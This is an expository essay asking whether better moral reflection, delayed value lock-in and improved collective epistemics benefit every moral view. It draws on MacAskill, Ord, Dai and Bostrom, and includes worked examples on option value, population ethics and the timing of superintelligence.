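# Whether better moral reflection is good on every moral view

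## What the claim says and how to test it

Moral reflection is thinking aimed at finding and correcting errors in one's own values. A moral view is a set of standards for judging outcomes or actions, such as Catholic moral teaching or total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering. Over the past decade, several philosophers who plan for the long-term future have looked for things worth promoting whichever moral view is right, because they are morally uncertain, meaning unsure which view is right. Better moral reflection is one of their main candidates. If it is good on every moral view, a utilitarian and a Catholic can support the same program now without first settling their disagreement. Otherwise, promoting it means helping some moral views at the expense of others.

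William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave an early version of the claim in a 2018 interview, which MichaelA excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill wanted society to commit only to things that seem "extremely good for basically whatever moral view" might prove correct. His examples were higher intelligence, better empirical understanding, more empathy, more time and more cooperation.

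MacAskill returned to the idea in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work). Viatopia is his word for a society on track to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. To describe such a society, he adapts John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very low risk of catastrophe.

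Reflection appears instead in a second list, of conditions that help a society steer toward the best futures, along with keeping options open and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. The placement matters because someone can agree that every society wants to avoid war and still doubt that every society wants its members to question their values.

### Three proposals that can come apart

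The claim covers moral reflection with the help of AI, better collective epistemics (how well a society forms and shares true beliefs), and delaying value lock-in (a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it). MacAskill treats these as separate projects in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). For reflection, he wants AI that helps people become more enlightened versions of themselves. For collective epistemics, he suggests AI fact-checkers and forecasters, an agency that rates AI models on whether they improve their users' beliefs, and voting methods that capture more of what voters think than a single cross on a ballot. To delay lock-in, he proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew them. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, is a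 precedent. Its members founded it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later.

Suppose that governments are negotiating a treaty to divide up the resources beyond the solar system. In one case, only reflection improves. Citizens discuss with an AI adviser whether future generations deserve a portion, and many change their minds, but false rumors about the treaty's contents keep circulating and the governments sign a permanent treaty next month. In a second case, AI fact-checkers correct the rumors, so everyone knows what the treaty contains, but nobody asks whether the principle behind the division is fair, and the treaty is still permanent. In a third case, the negotiators add a clause that ends the treaty after 20 years, but the public spends those years as misinformed and as sure of itself as before. Evidence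 that one of these changes is good on every moral view gives little support to the same claim about the other two.

MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape misses some central cases, such as rulers who shape society to their liking and could change their minds but won't. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave that set. Lock-in is then a large drop in uncertainty about which values will prevail, so it comes in degrees.

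MacAskill thinks advanced AI could cause such a drop quite suddenly. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original now and then to check that later versions have not drifted. Rulers who never die could have a similar effect, as could citizens designed to approve of the regime.

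Forethought's conditions for viatopia include enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. Postponing the lock-in of values for a long time may therefore require making some institutions hard to change early on, and people who dislike those institutions will not experience the arrangement as open.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of the program is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is worth doing before acting irreversibly. *What is existential security* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first lowers the risk of existential catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects, then sets about achieving its potential.

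Proposed lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* attributes "centuries (or more)" to Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years to the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, thousands or millions to the writer Wei Dai, and perhaps a million to MacAskill. These figures are loose. In another interview from the same year, MacAskill pictured some 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years.

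Some critics doubt that such a period could exist. According to the EA Forum Wiki, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson argue that making humanity safe would already require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions that the long reflection was meant to precede. Owen Cotton-Barratt, quoted in Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), thinks reflection may be an ongoing process that continues far into the future, dealing with new questions as they arise. The claim that reflection is good on every view can be true even if both objections are correct, because it requires only that more reflection is better than less and that later lock-in is better than earlier, whether or not anyone sets aside an era for reflection.

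### What "positive under every moral view" could mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that for each moral view, more reflection leads to a better outcome in expectation by that view's own standards. Nihilism, the view that nothing matters, is an exception because it ranks no outcome above another. MacAskill's answer, in Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, is that a decision-maker can set nihilism aside, since no choice goes badly by its standards either. One can also invent a view whose only rule is never to question anything, which reflection would break by definition. The literal reading is worth testing only on views that people hold or might sensibly come to hold. Even with that limit it is very demanding, because it is false if people who hold just one of those views have good grounds to object to more reflection.

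On a weaker reading, the claim is that reflection is better on most views, weighted by credence, the degree of belief a person gives to each view. Suppose someone gives 60 percent credence to views on which reflection is an improvement and 40 percent to views on which it is a loss. The weaker claim then holds for that person, and reflection may be the sensible choice. It may not be if the improvement would be mild and the loss disastrous, because credence alone doesn't account for how much is at stake. The weaker claim also gives people who hold the views on which reflection is a loss no reason to go along. Because credences differ, a Benedictine abbot and a utilitarian could both apply this reading correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

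The phrase can also be a political prediction that nobody will oppose reflection. MacAskill suggested something like this in 2018, when he hoped that many different people could support one vision and coordinate on it. But a lack of opposition is weak evidence that something is good by people's own standards. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate, the grantmaker Tyler John described attempts to change the long-run course of civilization as "longterm power grabs" by people with a certain set of values. John admitted that this was cynical and oversimplified, and added that such attempts meet little competition because few people are trying to control the distant future. If so, a lack of opposition may show only that most people are not looking that far ahead. Conversely, MacAskill granted in the same debate that people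 will sometimes resist what is in fact best, when it demands sacrifices from those now alive or in power.

The literal reading implies the credence-weighted reading, at least for anyone whose credence is spread over views on which something matters. It does not imply the political reading.

### Present values and reflected values

"By that view's own standards" could refer to the values a person's behavior suggests or to their idealized values, meaning the values they would hold after reflecting under conditions they endorse. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill jokingly imagines that he robs a convenience store every morning, buys heroin and injects it. A friend who wanted to do him a favor, and who inferred his wishes from his behavior, would buy him heroin. That is plainly the wrong favor, and MacAskill explains that a good friend considers what an idealized version of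 him would want.

A view can do badly by the first standard and well by the second. One example is the view of Aristotle, whom MacAskill cites as a brilliant and morally committed thinker who went terribly wrong. Aristotle defended slavery as a precondition for some people having good things in life. A process of reflection that ends in abolition destroys something that good lives depend on, according to the values he held, but is a great improvement according to the values he would have held after going through it, assuming it would have changed his mind.

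Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, may reply that Aristotle was wrong and that his opinion of the result hardly matters. Even if they are right, this reply replaces the claim that reflection is good on every moral view with a different one, because the original claim covers false views too.

How far the two standards diverge for someone depends on what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a philosophical distinction between wanting the good *de dicto* and wanting it *de re*. People who want it *de dicto* want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, so they can welcome a change of mind as a discovery. People who want it *de re* want a particular thing, such as the survival of a language or a forest. If reflection makes them stop caring about the forest, that is a loss by the standards they started with.

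Both attitudes appeared in the 2025 symposium. MacAskill asked John whether his values might change slightly by 2026, so that he should already be looking for ways to bind himself. John said yes, and worried that the best course might be to have his brain preserved at once, in the hope of a later upload with his values "fully locked in and extrapolated". Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, was calmer. He sees no value in creating happy people for their own sake, and he expected to endorse this view after idealized reflection. If he is right, his present and reflected values give the same verdict. A commenter, OscarD, doubted that anyone should be close to certain about such a hard question, given how limited human minds are and how different later views on ethics might be.

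Reflection passes too easily when it is judged by the values it produces, and it may not produce a unique set of values. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a person who would confidently adopt very different values on different runs of the reflection, depending on subtle details of the set-up. There is no single correct way to say what this person's idealized values are, so the question of whether reflection is good by those values has several answers. It is a more impressive result if reflection is good by a view's present values. If it is good only by the reflected values, people who currently hold the view still have grounds for complaint.

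### A small model

A formula makes it easier to see where a view could gain or lose. It is this reference's own illustration:

V = s × e × (1 − d) − h

V is how well the future goes by the standards of one moral view. The other letters stand for:

- s, the view's share of influence over the future, from 0 to 1
- e, how well its holders achieve their aims with the influence they have, also from 0 to 1
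- d, the fraction of that value lost through delay
- h, the harm that others do, as judged by the view in question and measured in the same units as V

The three proposals affect different variables. Reflection changes s when people switch views, and it raises e when they come to understand their own aims better. Better collective epistemics mainly affects e, since people who know more about the world choose better means. Later lock-in tends to raise d, and it leaves s unsettled for longer. The size of d depends heavily on the view. A million-year delay is only about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the half a billion to a billion years that MacAskill gives the Earth, but it is far too long for someone who wanted something within their lifetime.

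In this case, d and h are zero. Views A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of the influence, and everyone achieves their aims at a rate of 0.4. After reflection, many of A's supporters have switched to B, and the shares are 30, 50 and 20 percent.

| View | Share before | Share after | V before (e = 0.4) | V after if e = 0.8 | V after if e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
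| B | 30% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If e doubles to 0.8, A gains despite losing two fifths of its influence. If e reaches only 0.6, A is worse off than if nobody had reflected. A breaks even when e is two thirds. Even at 0.8, A's gain is not very secure. A's value rises from 0.20 to 0.24, so a delay that reduced that value by more than a sixth would eliminate the gain, as would any added harm above 0.04.

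The formula treats value as linear in resources, so twice the resources produce twice the value, without limit. Many views don't treat value this way. MacAskill asked the symposium to imagine a large and flourishing society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun, in about five billion years. Civilization could affect roughly 10^22 stars, so on a linear view this society achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value. But by MacAskill's common-sense intuitions, it is already more than halfway to the best possible future. For someone who shares those intuitions, a drop in s from 0.5 to 0.3 would matter very little.

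The estimate also depends on how narrowly a view is defined. John expected civilization to attain about 0.0001 percent of all possible value, partly because he thought that at most a handful of people shared his exact values. When MacAskill questioned him, he tried a broader category, hedonistic consequentialists (people who judge acts by the pleasure and pain they cause). He guessed that there was a 1 in 30 chance that such people would all end up wanting much the same thing, and that 1 in 20 of the elite would join them, which gave them 1/600 of the resources. He said he was making the numbers up, but the broader definition raised the expected share more than a thousandfold.

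However moral views are divided up, their shares of influence sum to one. If reflection increases one view's influence, the others' combined influence falls by the same amount. This would hold even if every living person received an equal and permanent share of the universe (MacAskill once floated about a thousand galaxies each), because a view would still lose influence whenever its holders changed their minds. Since reflection cannot increase every view's influence, it can only benefit every view by making people better at achieving their aims, including through bargains with one another, or by leading them to do less harm by each other's standards.

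Read literally, the claim is about what is better in expectation, but people have different expectations. The supporters of A, B and C may each believe that careful thinkers will adopt their view. They might forecast shares of 60, 40 and 30 percent for themselves, which add up to 130 percent. All three groups would then sincerely favor reflection as a way to gain influence, and at least one of them would be mistaken.

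## The case that more reflection is good on almost any view

Defenders of reflection worry that everyone alive today, themselves included, may be badly wrong about what matters, and that humanity could make the mistake permanent by settling space or building superintelligence too soon. They do not usually argue that reflection will win converts to their own views.

Toby Ord is hopeful about what patience could achieve. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) finds that persecution has clearly declined over the centuries and that personal freedom and political equality have risen. He adds that people have only just begun to notice what the meat industry does to animals. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he defends his three phases as what humanity would choose if it could act as a single agent. That agent would put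 out the fires and install sprinklers before deciding how to use its resources.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* describes in more detail how a reflecting society might work. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical essay that quotes him at length, he wants more cultural and intellectual diversity. He also wants fairly free migration, because people's choice to move to a society is some evidence that life there is better for them. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and stop any one culture from conquering the rest, possibly by limiting how populous a country can become. A reviewer for Prospect thought this approach was broadly right because it protects the contest between moral opinions instead of relying entirely on one of them.

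The arguments for more reflection have to work even for moral anti-realists, who deny that any moral claim is true independently of what people think, and for people who are already confident of their values.

### What past societies would have spread

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a writer at Forethought, suggests that if people had reached other star systems a few hundred years ago, they would probably have taken slavery with them. Settlers sixty years ago would have taken segregation, and settlers today might take factory farming. Past societies believed, as ours does, that they had avoided major moral error, and the writer sees no reason to think that ours is the first to be right.

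Intelligence and good intentions offer little protection against moral error. Defenders of more reflection cite Immanuel Kant as well as Aristotle. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, describe Kant as an early proponent of universal democracy who thought that women had no place in civil society and that illegitimate children should receive fewer legal protections.

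This is a good argument for humility, but it does not show that reflection is good on every view. Abolition is a loss by the slaveholders' standards and by Aristotle's, and the example persuades modern readers because they don't share those standards.

Anti-realists have a further reason for caution. Even if values drifted at random from one century to the next, every generation would find its ancestors repugnant and see history as slowly approaching its own views, so being appalled by the past is weak evidence of progress. But an anti-realist can count a change as an improvement if people in the past would have accepted the reasons for it. For instance, Aristotle's defense of slavery rested partly on an economic claim, and machines that do household work are evidence against that claim.

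The cause of the change also matters. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post by the writer Wei Dai, gives most of the credit to technology, arguing that machines made slaves less useful and video made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. If so, the history of abolition is weaker evidence for the power of moral thinking than defenders suppose.

The historical argument should slightly worry even people who are confident of their values. They can point out that many abolitionists were confident too, and were right. But confident people have contradicted one another throughout history, so many of them must have been mistaken, and we can't tell which ones by how confident they were.

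### What a wrong theory costs

A civilization with very advanced technology would get far more of whatever it aimed at than of anything else. *For A Deep Reflection* concludes from this that seemingly small disagreements in moral theory can have enormous practical effects. Suppose that only pleasure and pain matter, but our descendants fill the galaxy with minds whose desires are satisfied. They would miss nearly all the value they could have created, because the arrangement that satisfies the most desires is very unlikely to produce the most pleasure.

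Population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people, supplies a worse case. Totalism ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If one future has a trillion people at welfare 1 and another has a billion people at welfare 100, the larger population scores 1 trillion under totalism and the smaller one scores 100 billion. Under a critical-level view with a threshold of 5, the larger population scores minus 4 trillion and the smaller one scores 95 billion, so the better future under totalism is a catastrophe under the critical-level view.

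In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025) compare the search for a near-best future to an expedition looking for an uninhabited island. A large island close to port is easy to reach even with poor navigation, but reaching a small, distant one depends almost entirely on navigation, and reflection is a way of improving it.

In *Beyond Maxipok*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that few possible futures come close to the best achievable one, because reaching them requires many correct decisions. He argues that nobody gets all of these right by luck, so if the future is great, some process was almost certainly making good decisions systematically. Suppose there are 20 independent decisions with two options each. Guessing gets all 20 right about once in a million tries, but a process that is right 95 percent of the time on each decision gets all 20 right about 36 percent of the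 time.

Cotton-Barratt calls the goal "good reflective governance" and expects it to be self-sustaining, because a good process would take care to hand the future to one at least as good. But bad processes can sustain themselves too. A thoughtful dictatorship could reflect for a million years and still overlook what is valuable. Since nobody yet knows the ingredients of a good process, he advises against committing to any particular version now. He would rather encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society. He worries more about leaving an ingredient out at the start than about including too many, since a good process can discard what it doesn't need.

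Cotton-Barratt mostly believes that adequate processes would converge on similar values, which others doubt. But he says his conclusion needs only the weaker assumption that we are currently roughly indifferent between those processes. Many people with firm values are not indifferent. A committed totalist, for example, would much prefer a process that ends in totalism.

For someone confident in a moral theory, the case for reflection depends heavily on how much power they have. Suppose that a totalist is 90 percent sure of their theory, and that acting on a wrong theory achieves almost nothing. If they could impose totalism today, they would have a 90 percent chance of success, so they should prefer reflection only if it is more than 90 percent likely to find the right theory and get people to act on it. If they have little power, there might be only a 5 percent chance that totalism guides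 the settlement of space without reflection, and otherwise a scramble for resources that serves no theory. Their chance of success is then 90 percent of 5 percent, or 4.5 percent, which reflection could easily beat. *For A Deep Reflection* predicts that an unplanned scramble would be catastrophic, so the argument is strong for nearly everyone, and weakest for those who are about to take over the world.

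Anti-realists can't say that a theory is wrong in the realist's sense. *For A Deep Reflection* replies that nobody has to believe in objective beauty to see that careful thought is the best way to make the universe beautiful. That is plausible for people who know roughly what they find beautiful and need help achieving it, but less clear for people whose idea of beauty would change as they reflected.

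In the comments on Dai's post, one participant tried to show that there is something to get wrong even if anti-realism is true. Someone asked for the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number might use the best procedure they can think of and find only 2 and 7 after a century of searching. Their answer is still wrong if the number has other factors, however much they endorse the procedure. Another commenter objected that a number has its factors whether or not anyone looks for them, while on some anti-realist accounts the output of the procedure is itself the goal, so there is no separate right answer to miss. The analogy therefore assumes what the anti-realist denies. An anti-realist can still fear a procedure that they would reject if they saw how it worked, such as hypnosis, but that is a reason to want *good* reflection, not necessarily more of it.

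### Keeping choices open

In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA excerpted, MacAskill concluded that morally uncertain people should put a lot of weight on option value, the value of keeping choices open until they know more. Viatopia rests on the same idea. In his essay for Forethought, he compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travelers who climb to higher ground to look around. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which chooses the destination now, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He doubts that protopianism could cope with superintelligence, because many huge problems would arrive at once and someone would have to decide which came first.

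A simple example shows where option value comes from. Suppose you are 70 percent sure that settling space would be good (worth 10) and 30 percent sure that it would be bad (worth minus 10). Settling now has an expected value of 4. If you wait until the answer is clear, and your successors settle only if it is good, the expected value is 7. Waiting is therefore worth 3, ignoring anything lost in the meantime. It is worth only 0.1 if you are 99 percent sure that settling is good, and nothing if you are certain.

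A person who is certain of both their values and the facts gains nothing from keeping a choice open. But few people are certain of the facts, so the argument has some force even for those who will never change their values. Anti-realists also have a reason to wait, because they can be wrong about what settling space would be like. If they expect to endorse their own later reflection, they have another reason.

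The example also depends on the successors acting on the answer. If they would settle space whatever the answer, waiting is worth nothing to anyone. The best-known reply to the argument, which began as a dispute about human extinction, rests on this point. People who were unsure whether humanity's future would be good had reasoned that survival is safer, because our descendants can always decide later not to spread.

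Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that those descendants would need good values and a good understanding of what space settlement would bring. They would also have to put moral reasons ahead of strong economic incentives and coordinate so well that no group left to settle space on its own. A little progress on each of these does not help, because people who fall short on any of them will probably settle anyway. Descendants who manage all of it would probably have settled space in a fairly decent way, so the option adds little value in their case. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI whose goals conflict with ours, and they would not use the option. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled this with a 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future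 from −0.9 to 0.9, the option was worth 0.07. They still judged efforts to prevent extinction to be good on most consequentialist views, but mainly for other reasons.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post from 2023, argues that if the inhabitants of a world could reflect carefully and agree to end a dystopia, it probably wouldn't be a dystopia in the first place. The post also quotes the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, who notes that if settlement starts before enough collective reflection, the distances between civilizations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority. Ord accepts that an option can go unused. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines humanity following a bad path for millions of years and never turning back, even though it could at any time.

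One commenter complained that the post's title made it sound like an attack on option value in general, when its target was the option-value argument for preventing extinction. That seems right. If an open choice is valuable only when the people making it are thoughtful and coordinated, then making people more thoughtful and coordinated raises its value. The post's objection is much more damaging to a program that only delays lock-in than to one that improves reflection, since the extra years may go unused, or a more ruthless government may come to power in the meantime.

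Another commenter on the 2023 post argued that option value is most useful to people when they make the choice themselves, which is a problem for those with firm values because humanity as a whole may choose very differently from them. The commenter imagined AIs that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead. That reflection would not reassure someone who doesn't value paperclips or staples.

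### Whether the present amount is right

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that people who don't want more reflection before big decisions should probably want less, since it would be a strange coincidence if the present amount were exactly right. Most people are reluctant to say that humanity should think less before transforming the universe, so they have to accept that it should think more.

The argument doesn't depend on moral realism, because the right amount of reflection can be whatever is best by a person's own standards. It gives some reason not to defend the current amount merely because it is the status quo, but it does not show whether more or less would be better. The case for more rests on the separate assumption that careful thinking usually improves decisions, and someone who believes that modern societies already question too much can consistently choose less. Someone confident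 in their values might want less reflection among those who agree with them and more among everyone else.

Treating reflection as a single quantity is also odd. A reader of the essay pointed out that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against the world. If each step is 95 percent reliable and a single error spoils the result, a chain of 14 steps is more likely to be wrong than right. The reader was happy for people to reflect while they expand into space, but didn't want them to delay expansion for long.

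*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* develops this worry. Groups that misunderstand the world suffer for it in war and commerce, and engineering rewards people who can follow an argument. If a society gives up growth and competition in order to think, ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or because doubters lose their friends. In an economy that doesn't grow, people can get richer only at someone else's expense, so they have more reason to use moral arguments against each other. The essay also objects that MacAskill wants migration to show which societies are better, but a limit on population could force the most attractive countries to close their borders.

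MacAskill does not clearly propose to end economic growth, as the essay concedes, so this criticism applies to one way the plan might turn out. Still, it shows that "more reflection" can mean more hours of thought under conditions that make each hour less useful. The coincidence argument does not answer this criticism, because it does not take into account the conditions under which people reflect.

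### Dai's alternative

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, accepts that humanity should not rush but thinks "reflection" is the wrong name for what it needs, because the word suggests that people have merely lacked the time to think. Dai believes people are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely, and that correcting these flaws will take a long time and may fail.

Dai lists eight human flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance or greater intelligence. People have no workable moral framework, since consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics all have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't realize it; Dai's examples are FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and the early years of MIRI, an AI safety institute. In most places morality works as a status game that discourages careful thought. People are largely motivated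 by competition for power and rank, which they rarely discuss when they plan for the future. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. Nobody understands what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it. Finally, people underestimate how connected these problems are, so they are too quick to trust partial solutions, such as an AI that faithfully does what humans want.

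One commenter in the discussion disputed the list, attributing FTX to fraud and bad incentives. The commenter also suspected that status-seeking motivates useful work that nobody would otherwise do, and saw large-scale coordination, which Dai mentions only in passing, as the real bottleneck.

If Dai is right, the assumption that careful thinking usually improves decisions needs qualifying, because people who are overconfident and easily misled may think for a long time and become more attached to their mistakes. Dai finds hope in the fact that humans have somehow made progress on these problems over a very long time. That progress may continue if they preserve the conditions for it and give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

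Ord replied that this is pretty much how he sees the long reflection. He would endorse both ideas as parts of the same thing and regards Dai's list as a useful account of the abilities people would have to improve along the way. He would add scientific knowledge, especially about what is physically achievable and which steps are irreversible. He was not fully convinced that humans are bad at philosophy, or even sure how to define that claim clearly.

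Ord and Dai still differ about the order. In *The Precipice*, humanity secures itself against catastrophe before it reflects. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because humanity's flaws could lead reflection to the wrong conclusions, or lead people to end it early out of overconfidence. Ord would keep his order, though he conceded that removing every trap before reflection begins is a simplification. He expects the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

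He is less worried than Dai about a bad start, partly because he doesn't want a formal structure. Philosophy, politics, civil society and religion produced the moral progress of the last three thousand years without one, and an official procedure might get stuck. The lack of a formal structure makes the proposal easier to accept for people who would dread a world council of philosophers, but harder to describe, and it is also harder to say how anyone would know that it had gone wrong.

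### Before or after superintelligence

Dai asked Ord whether the long reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered that he had pictured it coming before, and he thought MacAskill had too. The transition to superintelligence is dangerous, and humanity doesn't have to take that risk to think. In a well-managed world, people would instead develop narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica.

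Ord also rejected the idea that the long reflection would ban all new technology until someone proved it safe. He considers this a straw man and attributes it to critics such as Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. The restrictions would apply to radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, and people could still take those steps once they judged them worthwhile.

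MacAskill's statements from 2018 do not fit this recollection very well, because they seem to describe a society that has already built something close to superintelligence. He called the long reflection a time when humanity already has "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". In another interview that year, he imagined obedient AIs running the economy and said it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred to have AI agents do moral philosophy and present arguments while people kept the final judgment, at least at first.

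Viatopia is clearly meant to come after superintelligence. Forethought also published MacAskill's essay on it under the title *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, and he treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. *For A Deep Reflection* likewise relies on superintelligence to do much of the planning, and says that AI could fit more progress into a few years than humans could make in a thousand.

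What people are asked to support depends on whether reflection comes before or after superintelligence. To reflect first, humanity has to stop or greatly slow AI development, and everyone counting on AI's benefits has to wait. If reflection comes afterwards, humanity has to build superintelligence using its present values and judgment, then trust the superintelligence to help correct them. Dai thinks humans are too flawed to attempt this safely. On that view, people would still be easy to manipulate with a plausible argument when the AI philosophers in MacAskill's plan arrived.

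## Views on which waiting is costly

On some moral views, waiting for superintelligence hardly matters. On others, it is a disaster for the people who die in the meantime, and better values among their descendants do not make up for it.

### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarians seem to have the most reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about 10^13 stars that includes our galaxy, could support. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the region. If the inhabitants were minds running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

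The losses from waiting are small compared with the total at stake, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster produced value at a steady rate for a billion years, waiting 10,000 years would lose 0.001 percent of the total, and waiting 10 million years would lose one percent. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point. Much the same holds for anyone who values friendship or art instead of pleasure, as long as they add these goods up across people and don't count later ones for much less.

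Bostrom was weighing delay against safety. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the argument to moral error. The participant argued that launching a superintelligence with humanity's 2025 values might itself be an existential catastrophe by the standards of later values, so a wise society would be prepared to wait for millennia. On the billion-year assumption, a total utilitarian should accept 10,000 years of reflection if it raises the chance of a near-best future by even 0.001 percentage points. Total utilitarians therefore can't reasonably object to the time reflection takes, though they may still object that it would convert people to some other theory.

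### People who are alive now

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, so creating happy people has no value in itself. The 10^29 lives per second therefore don't count, and the deaths of existing people matter most.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The number of preventable deaths during a delay is roughly the annual figure multiplied by the length of the delay in years and by the chance that advanced AI would have prevented a given death. If that chance is 50 percent, a ten-year delay means about 310 million preventable deaths. If it is 10 percent, the total is 62 million. The total can't grow forever, because almost nobody alive today would still be alive after a century.

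On this view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. If every death counts equally and AI would have prevented half of the deaths during the delay, that reduction is worth a delay of a little over two and a half years. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of more than 10 million years for the same reduction.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through the person-affecting case, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases expected lifespan unless the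 chance that it kills everyone is above roughly 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 33 percent.

In Bostrom's next model, the launch can be delayed for more safety research, which lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. At that rate, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and there is no reason to wait if it starts at 5 percent. Very slow safety progress usually favors an early launch too, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

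Bostrom also considers a version in which research goes much faster once developers have the finished system to study. He concludes that the best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

The very short waits depend partly on a simplification. The model gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8 percent of people do (62 million out of 8.2 billion). Most deaths happen in old age, so a smaller share of the population dies during a short delay than the model implies. With the lower rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait starting from a 20 percent risk is roughly a decade instead of eight months. That is still much shorter than a long reflection, but it is enough time for a serious public debate.

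The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. By that standard, a plan certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would be acceptable if it let the other three live for 1,400 years. Many people with person-affecting views would reject the plan, because giving three people long lives doesn't resolve the complaint of the 97 who die. Some people with a personal stake in the outcome also don't want to hurry. *Full speed ahead*, written by a 58-year-old, describes Bostrom's position as abhorrent in present circumstances and the race to superintelligence as a threat to the writer's own chances of reaching 65.

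Bostrom presents the paper as a partial assessment and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the person-affecting stance as one part of a more complex view. That stance still matters here, because a claim about every moral view has to cover people who accept it.

The old, the sick and the poor have much more to lose from delay than others do. They also have less to lose from a failed launch, and many would not live to see a safer one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore finds that giving extra weight to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier. But the best date is later on the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, because the young then have the most to lose from a hasty launch. Bostrom rejects this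 view, mainly because old age would be very different if people were healthy.

### Impatience, urgent wrongs and fading values

People with a pure time preference care less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, a benefit postponed for ten years loses 26 percent of its value, so ten years of reflection must improve the outcome by about a third to be worthwhile, and a century must make it about 19 times as good.

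However, impatience isn't always a reason to launch sooner. In Bostrom's model, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. An early launch risks the next few decades for the sake of later centuries, which an impatient person cares little about. The effect weakens or reverses if life improves greatly right after launch, because an impatient person wants that improvement soon.

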